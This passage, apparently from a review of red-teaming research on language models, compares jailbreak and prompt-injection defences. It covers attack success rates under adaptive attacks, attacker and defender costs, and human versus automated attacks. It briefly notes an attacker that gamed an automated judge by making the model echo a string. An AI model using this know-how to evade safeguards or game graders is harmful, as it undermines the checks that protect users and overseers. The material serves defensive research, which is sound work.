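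The result still shows that a model can recognise familiar ingredients in attacks it hasn't trained on, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* would predict. It is weaker evidence about attacks built from unfamiliar ingredients.

In a more direct test, Pu and colleagues trained the model on operations from two or three of five attacks, then tested it on the remaining attacks. Reinforcement learning lowered ASR on those attacks too. Operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack transferred well, while those from PAIR and FlipAttack helped less. Pu and colleagues attribute this difference to how similar the training and test attacks were. Their defence seems to generalise mainly to attacks that resemble those used in training.

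The bonus for new operations may have contributed a good deal. On the four attacks in the table, training on worked examples alone left Qwen with an ASR of 12.87% to 32.73%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to between 8.32% and 21.75%, and the full method to between 2.45% and 6.32%. (The paper's breakdown of the training stages gives different final figures for Qwen, but they are identical to the ones it reports elsewhere for Llama.)

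The low rates also depend on the scoring. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A 4 means that the answer contained explicitly prohibited material but didn't fully carry out the request. ASR therefore excludes answers that many people would call partial failures of the defence. SafeDecoding's results are another reason for caution, since it makes no use of meta-operations and still held ASR to between 8% and 11%.

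The defence doesn't appear to work by refusing everything. After training, Qwen refused 8.15% of the requests in OR-Bench, which are harmless but sound harmful, down from 15.14% before. But none of the test attacks was designed with this defence in mind, and Pu and colleagues say they left multi-turn attacks and attacks with images largely unexplored.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences with much stronger attacks. Most of the original evaluations found attack success rates near zero, usually against fixed attacks or automated searches that did not adapt to the defence. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence and gave it plenty of computation.

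The table shows the share of goals that the adaptive attacks achieved. For defences that can protect different models, the results are with Gemini 2.5 Pro, except MELON's, which is with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Threat | Use of attacks in building the defence | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Trained the model on them | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Trained the model on them | 100% |
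| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Trained the model on them | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Trained a detector against them | Bypassed in every case |
| Protect AI | Prompt injection | Trained a filter on known examples | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Prompt injection | Trained a filter on known examples | 94% |
| PIGuard | Prompt injection | Trained a filter on known examples | 71% |
| Model Armor | Prompt injection | Not public | 90% |
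| RPO | Jailbreaks | Tuned a protective prompt on them | 98% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt injection | None | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | None | 95% |
| MELON | Prompt injection | None | 95% |

Adversarial training of the model itself did no better than the other defenses. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, fixed "Do Anything Now" prompts had an ASR of only 5.0% against Circuit Breakers, but in a different study, an attacker who could learn from the model's answers succeeded on every goal. The two studies used different harmful requests, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

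PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39.18% of ordinary tasks with it in place, compared with 74.23% without it.

Attackers succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked, but they didn't always need to know. Against MELON, the search succeeded on 76% of goals with no information about the defence and on 95% with full knowledge of it.

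The rates can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks and attack methods differed. Nasr and colleagues had to check the successful attacks by hand because automated scoring can go wrong. In one early case, the attacker earned a high score by repeating a string until the model echoed it.

Human attackers succeeded more often than the automated search for prompt injections. More than 500 people joined a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test the search. The search succeeded in 69% of those scenarios. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, and the best individual who tried every scenario succeeded in 75%. The group had an advantage because hundreds of people could attempt each scenario, while the search ran only once. Even so, a defence that withstands an automated adaptive attack may still fail against a human attacker.

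### Would attacks inside the loop have helped?

Nasr and colleagues argue that the trained defences failed because their developers relied on attacks that were fixed in advance or too weak. They write that adversarial training in image recognition has produced meaningful robustness only when the attack is optimised inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. This is an argument for continuous red-teaming over a single batch of attacks, though the evidence comes from a different field.

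Data Sentinel comes closest to testing the argument on language models. It trains a detector with a minimax objective, so that the detector learns to perform well against the strongest attack the training procedure can find. Nasr and colleagues still bypassed it every time. This shows that including an attacker in training isn't enough to make a detector robust. But the result covers one small detector, whose training attacks may have been too narrow, so it doesn't rule out that loops with stronger attackers would work.

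The attack on Data Sentinel also shows that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is. The detector blocked almost everything at first, but partway through its training, the attacker found a few examples that partly worked, refined them quickly and settled on a reliable attack.

### What the training added to the attacker's work

Nasr and colleagues set out to learn whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Assessing the defences at a fixed attacker budget therefore requires the query counts. MetaSecAlign is a useful comparison because it is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist prompt injection. The search could use up to 800 queries on each of 80 AI agent tasks.

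With a fixed attack template, the attack success rate was 35% for the original Llama and 5% for MetaSecAlign. The improvement carried over to a new setting, since MetaSecAlign's training involved no tool use. Under the adaptive search, the rates rose to 100% and 96%, a difference of about three tasks. MetaSecAlign completed more ordinary tasks than Llama (73.20% compared with 56.70%), so the training didn't make the model less useful.

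The attacker did need more queries. Among tasks where the search succeeded, the median before the first success rose from 14 to 37. A test limited to about 20 queries per task would therefore have shown a clear improvement, while the 800-query test shows almost none. Both results could be correct. The extra queries matter most where a company watches for repeated attempts.

With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini was harder to break than any other model in this test. The fixed template never worked on it, and the search succeeded on 75% of tasks, with a median of 58 queries. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise this rate too. They don't examine why the model was harder to break, so its result can't be attributed to red-teaming.

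The 12 defences are older than OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6, and most were smaller efforts. GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of its indirect injection attempts against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 may well be much more robust than MetaSecAlign, but the published figures don't establish this, because OpenAI's rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, while MetaSecAlign's 96% is the share of goals that attackers achieved within hundreds of queries.

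## What the defender pays and whether studies hold it fixed

Query counts measure an attacker's effort against a finished defence. A developer choosing between continuous red-teaming and a single round before release also needs to know what each would cost.

### Costs that come once, every round or with every request

| Cost | When the developer pays it | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Building or training the attacker | Once, if later rounds can reuse it | A stronger attacker, or a new one for each release |
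| Querying the model and judging its answers | Every round | More goals, more attempts per goal, more judges |
| Human review | Every round | Unreliable judges, subjects that need experts |
| Retraining and retesting | Every round | A larger model, more tests |
| Running filters or longer reasoning | With every request | More traffic |
| Over-refusal | With every request | More traffic, more users with sensitive but legitimate questions |
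| Lost benign utility | With every request | More traffic, harder tasks |

How often a defender has to pay to train an attacker depends on how long the attacker stays useful. If GPT-Red can also attack OpenAI's next three models, OpenAI can spread the large cost of training it over all of them, but if each release needs a new attacker, OpenAI has to pay for training every time.

Costs that grow with traffic can exceed the others. Suppose the invented company, which pays $20,000 a round, serves 100 million requests a month. A filter that adds 0.02 cents to the cost of each request would add $20,000 a month. If it also wrongly refused 0.05% of requests, that would be 50,000 wrong refusals a month. An extra round that halved the filter's running cost would pay for itself in two months, even if it stopped no new attacks. Anthropic's redesign of its filters, which cut their computation about 29-fold,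 may have saved money this way.

### What AutoRedTeamer's savings count

Most published prices cover only the search for attacks. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak system with two agents. One searches recent research for new attack methods, writes code for the promising ones and tests them. The other chooses and combines attacks for each harmful request, using a record of what has worked before.

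Zhou and colleagues report a higher attack success rate (ASR) than existing methods with 46% less computation. The table shows their results on 240 HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 70B. A call is one use of any language model, including the attacker.

| Attacker | ASR per goal | Calls per request | Calls beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 26 | – |
| TAP | 60% | 762 | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 8 | 60,000 |
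| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 14 | 82 |

The 46% matches the drop in calls from PAIR's 26 to AutoRedTeamer's 14. But AutoRedTeamer took longer, at 4 hours 25 minutes compared with PAIR's 1 hour 36 minutes. It also wasn't the strongest attacker on every model. Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 69% of goals and AutoDAN-Turbo on 76%.

Which attacker needs the fewest calls depends on how often the developer uses it. For these 240 requests, AutoRedTeamer needed about 3,400 calls in total and AutoDAN-Turbo about 62,000. But once prepared, AutoDAN-Turbo makes six fewer calls per request, so its total would be lower after about 10,000 requests. A company that attacks every new version of its model might reach that number.

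Keeping a record of past attacks could also save a red-teaming loop some money. Without that record, AutoRedTeamer's ASR against GPT-4o fell from 69% to 43%, and its calls per request rose from 16 to 24. But the target models stayed the same throughout the study, and the record may be much less useful after a developer retrains a model. Zhou and colleagues also attacked three existing defences, but nobody updated those defences in response, so the study can't show what a more robust model would cost.

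### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

Human red-teamers are the main alternative to automated attackers. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a hacking-challenge website run by the security company Dreadnode. Many of the 30 challenges tested direct prompt injection, for example by asking users to extract a secret from a chatbot's instructions.

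Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded. Across user-challenge pairs, the success rate was 69.5% with automation and 47.6% by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8.0, so automation used about 59 times as many attempts per session for about 1.5 times the success rate. A company that pays for every answer and judgement might not find this worth the money, although automated attempts take much less human time.

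The gap in attempts comes partly from how Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these labels to sort the less obvious cases.

The success rates have a similar problem, because Mulla and colleagues counted a person-challenge pair as automated if the person used both methods. A person who failed by hand for an hour and then succeeded with a script therefore appears only as a success for automation. Of the 347 pairs counted as automated, 187 involved both methods. People who write scripts may also be more skilled or more determined than those who don't.

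Successful manual attacks were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. These times are counted from the first attempt, so they exclude any time spent writing the script beforehand. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in minutes, so automated attacks may have been used on harder challenges.

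They suggest that people should find promising ideas and let software explore variations. The advice is sensible, but their results don't test it. Mixed approaches succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones, perhaps because people combined methods when a challenge was hard.

Nasr and colleagues also advise caution about such comparisons because the average entrant in an open competition may be a beginner, and an attempt by a person costs a very different amount from an attempt by a program. The Crucible data can help a company choose its red-teamers, but they don't show whether red-teaming improves a defence, because Mulla and colleagues didn't retrain a model on the successful attacks and test it again.

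### Prices from 2026

Dollar costs are available for several newer systems. Two searches with *AutoRISE* (2026), a system whose agent develops new jailbreak strategies, took about 15 hours in total and cost $115.85 in fees. Judging accounted for between 54% and 72% of the fees because three judge models scored every answer. Testing the finished attacks on another model cost only $1 to $3.

*AgenticRed* (2026), which searches for better designs of jailbreak attackers, cost about $500 to $1,000 per search. Nearly all of this was for renting graphics processors to run its models for five days. This isn't directly comparable with the other system's cost, which was for fees to use hosted models.

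A low reported cost may leave out large expenses. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) puts the cost of preparing PIMiner, an attacker for prompt injection, at about $20. That figure excludes the attacker model, which was covered by a Claude Code subscription and would otherwise have been the largest expense.

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIMiner with three other attackers for indirect prompt injection on the same hardware. PIMiner needed only about two GPU-hours of training but used about 14 GPU-seconds per attempt, because it writes around ten thousand tokens each time. CtH used 1.8 GPU-seconds per attempt but took an estimated 78 GPU-hours to train. Including that training, spread over the roughly 95,000 attempts in the test, brings its total to at least 4.7 GPU-seconds per attempt. AutoPI, their own system, needed no training and used 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt.

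### Successful attacks cost more as the defence improves

These prices apply to models that were still fairly easy to attack. The developer's cost per successful attack is the cost per attempt divided by ASR, as in Miah and colleagues' calculation for attackers. *Agent Against Agent* estimates that 10,000 queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100, or about a cent each. At that price, 1,000 successful attacks cost $25 if 40% of attempts succeed and $20,000 if 0.05% succeed, the rate for GPT-Red's direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol.

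The prices that Timm and colleagues estimated for universal jailbreaks were likewise far higher on the more robust models.

A single round of red-teaming finds all its attacks early, when each costs less to find. Continuous red-teaming also finds attacks later, when each costs more, so an experiment that gives both arms the same number of successful attacks gives continuous red-teaming a larger budget.

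### Updating rules instead of retraining

A developer can save money on the update as well as on the search. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent rewrote a filter's rules after each successful jailbreak, which avoids the cost of retraining. Over four rounds, the share of new attacks that the filter blocked rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns needed for a successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.09.

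The filter also blocked slightly more jailbreaks from outside the loop, 99% instead of 96% in one test, and wrongly blocked few harmless requests. But 55% of the loop's own attacks still succeeded in the last round. Huang and colleagues didn't try giving the agent one large batch of attacks from the start, so it's unclear how much the repetition helped.

### How success grows with attack and defence computation

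*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines whether developers or attackers gain more from buying additional computation. Most of the experiments used classifiers, such as spam detectors. An attack succeeds if adding a meaningless string makes the model misclassify a text it had classified correctly. The models came from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters.

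Success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is the computation spent on the attack, the trend is roughly

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log κ + b

where a and b are constants that depend on the model, task and attack. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a were 1, doubling the computation would double the odds, and ASR would rise from 2% to 3.9%, or from 10% to 18%. A smaller a means that the attacker gains less from each doubling.

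The defence was a red-teaming loop. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 examples and added the results to a pool. They retrained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from ordinary text. On several tasks, ASR fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

The search for attacks needed more compute as the models improved. Howe and colleagues raised the number of attack steps from 8 to 64 over the course of training against the gradient-based attack GCG, because attacks of a fixed strength had almost stopped working in later rounds.

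To compare the two sides, they counted the computation for both searching and retraining as the defender's cost, D. They then estimated K, the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on one input. The relationship was approximately

K ∝ D^s

with s below 1 for every model size studied. If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's computation would increase the attacker's requirement by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their computation would then succeed more than 2% of the time. In this sense, attackers gain more from each increase.

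The defender doesn't necessarily have to use more computation than every attacker, because D covers training that protects the model on all inputs, while K covers an attack on just one. In an example with Pythia models on the spam task, the same amount of attack computation succeeded 50% of the time before adversarial training and less than 10% afterwards. The training used only about ten times as much computation as one such attack. A spammer with thousands of emails would have to repeat the attack thousands of times, unless one string worked on many of them.

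Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness, but more computation in total. They also became harder to attack relative to the computation used to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation, and model size made less difference in the Qwen2.5 family than in the older Pythia models.

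Training against one attack protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack that also adds a string at the end of the text. When the string appeared near the end rather than at it, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones often kept less. A string at the beginning defeated the protection at every size.

The results probably apply best to safety filters, many of which are also classifiers. They are weaker evidence about jailbreaks of current chatbots, because Howe and colleagues attacked chat models with harmful requests but adversarially trained only classifiers. GCG also needs access to a model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have. Current models are often much larger and sit behind filters, and people can attack them through long conversations. Both sides may well still gain from computation, but the values of a and s would need to be measured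 again. Ehghaghi and colleagues, for instance, found that the extra computation needed to break a larger chat model varied greatly with the type of attack.

### What each study holds fixed

| Study | What it tested | Attacker's budget | Defender's budget | Benign utility | One-off control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues (MART) | Harmful requests | Fixed test prompts | Not fixed | Measured | None |
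| Yun and colleagues (Active Attacks) | Harmful requests | One attempt per test prompt | Nearly fixed, though the loop took 5.8% longer | Knowledge and reasoning tests only | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues (Self-RedTeam) | Jailbreaks | Fixed for prepared attacks | Similar computing time, but more samples for self-play | Measured, including over-refusal | Partial, with plain requests only |
| Peng and colleagues (Rapid Response) | Jailbreaks | Fixed test attacks | Same number of examples for each method | Refusals measured | One update, no loop |
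| Cunningham and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Not fixed | Not fixed | Refusals measured | None |
| Wallace and colleagues (GPT-Red) | Mainly prompt injection | Limited queries | No equal computation reported | OpenAI reports no loss but gives no scores | Partial, in a smaller experiment |
| He and colleagues (PIPETTE) | Indirect prompt injection | About 250 attempts per task in adaptive tests | 250 search steps, but different batch sizes | Measured | One round, no loop |
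| Howe and colleagues | Mostly text classification | Measured as computation | Measured as computation, but varied | Accuracy on ordinary text measured | None |
| Huang and colleagues (RvB) | Jailbreaks | Turns per success measured | Not fixed | Wrong refusals measured | None for jailbreaks |

Researchers often fix the attacker's budget, at least by using the same test attacks on every model, but they rarely fix the defender's. Although most measure usefulness on benign requests, none of these studies tuned the competing models to be equally useful before comparing their attack success rates.

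No published experiment appears to compare continuous and one-off red-teaming of a language model at equal total defender cost. Active Attacks comes closest. Its loop used slightly more computing time, but probably not enough to explain the loop's advantage.

But Yun and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, and any increase would count against the loop. Their final defender also received all its safety training at once, so the experiment compares two ways of collecting attacks and doesn't show whether a developer should keep updating a released model.

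In a related comparison outside language models, Huang and colleagues tested their loop against a team of cooperating agents on repairing ten vulnerabilities in a pharmacy's management software, with similar amounts of computation. The loop did worse at first, overtook the team in the third round and had repaired 90% of the vulnerabilities by the fifth, using over 18% fewer tokens. It also never broke the software, whereas the team's repairs disrupted the service in up to 60% of cases. But the study's score combined results from several rounds, so even this comparison did not test the loop against a one-off effort.
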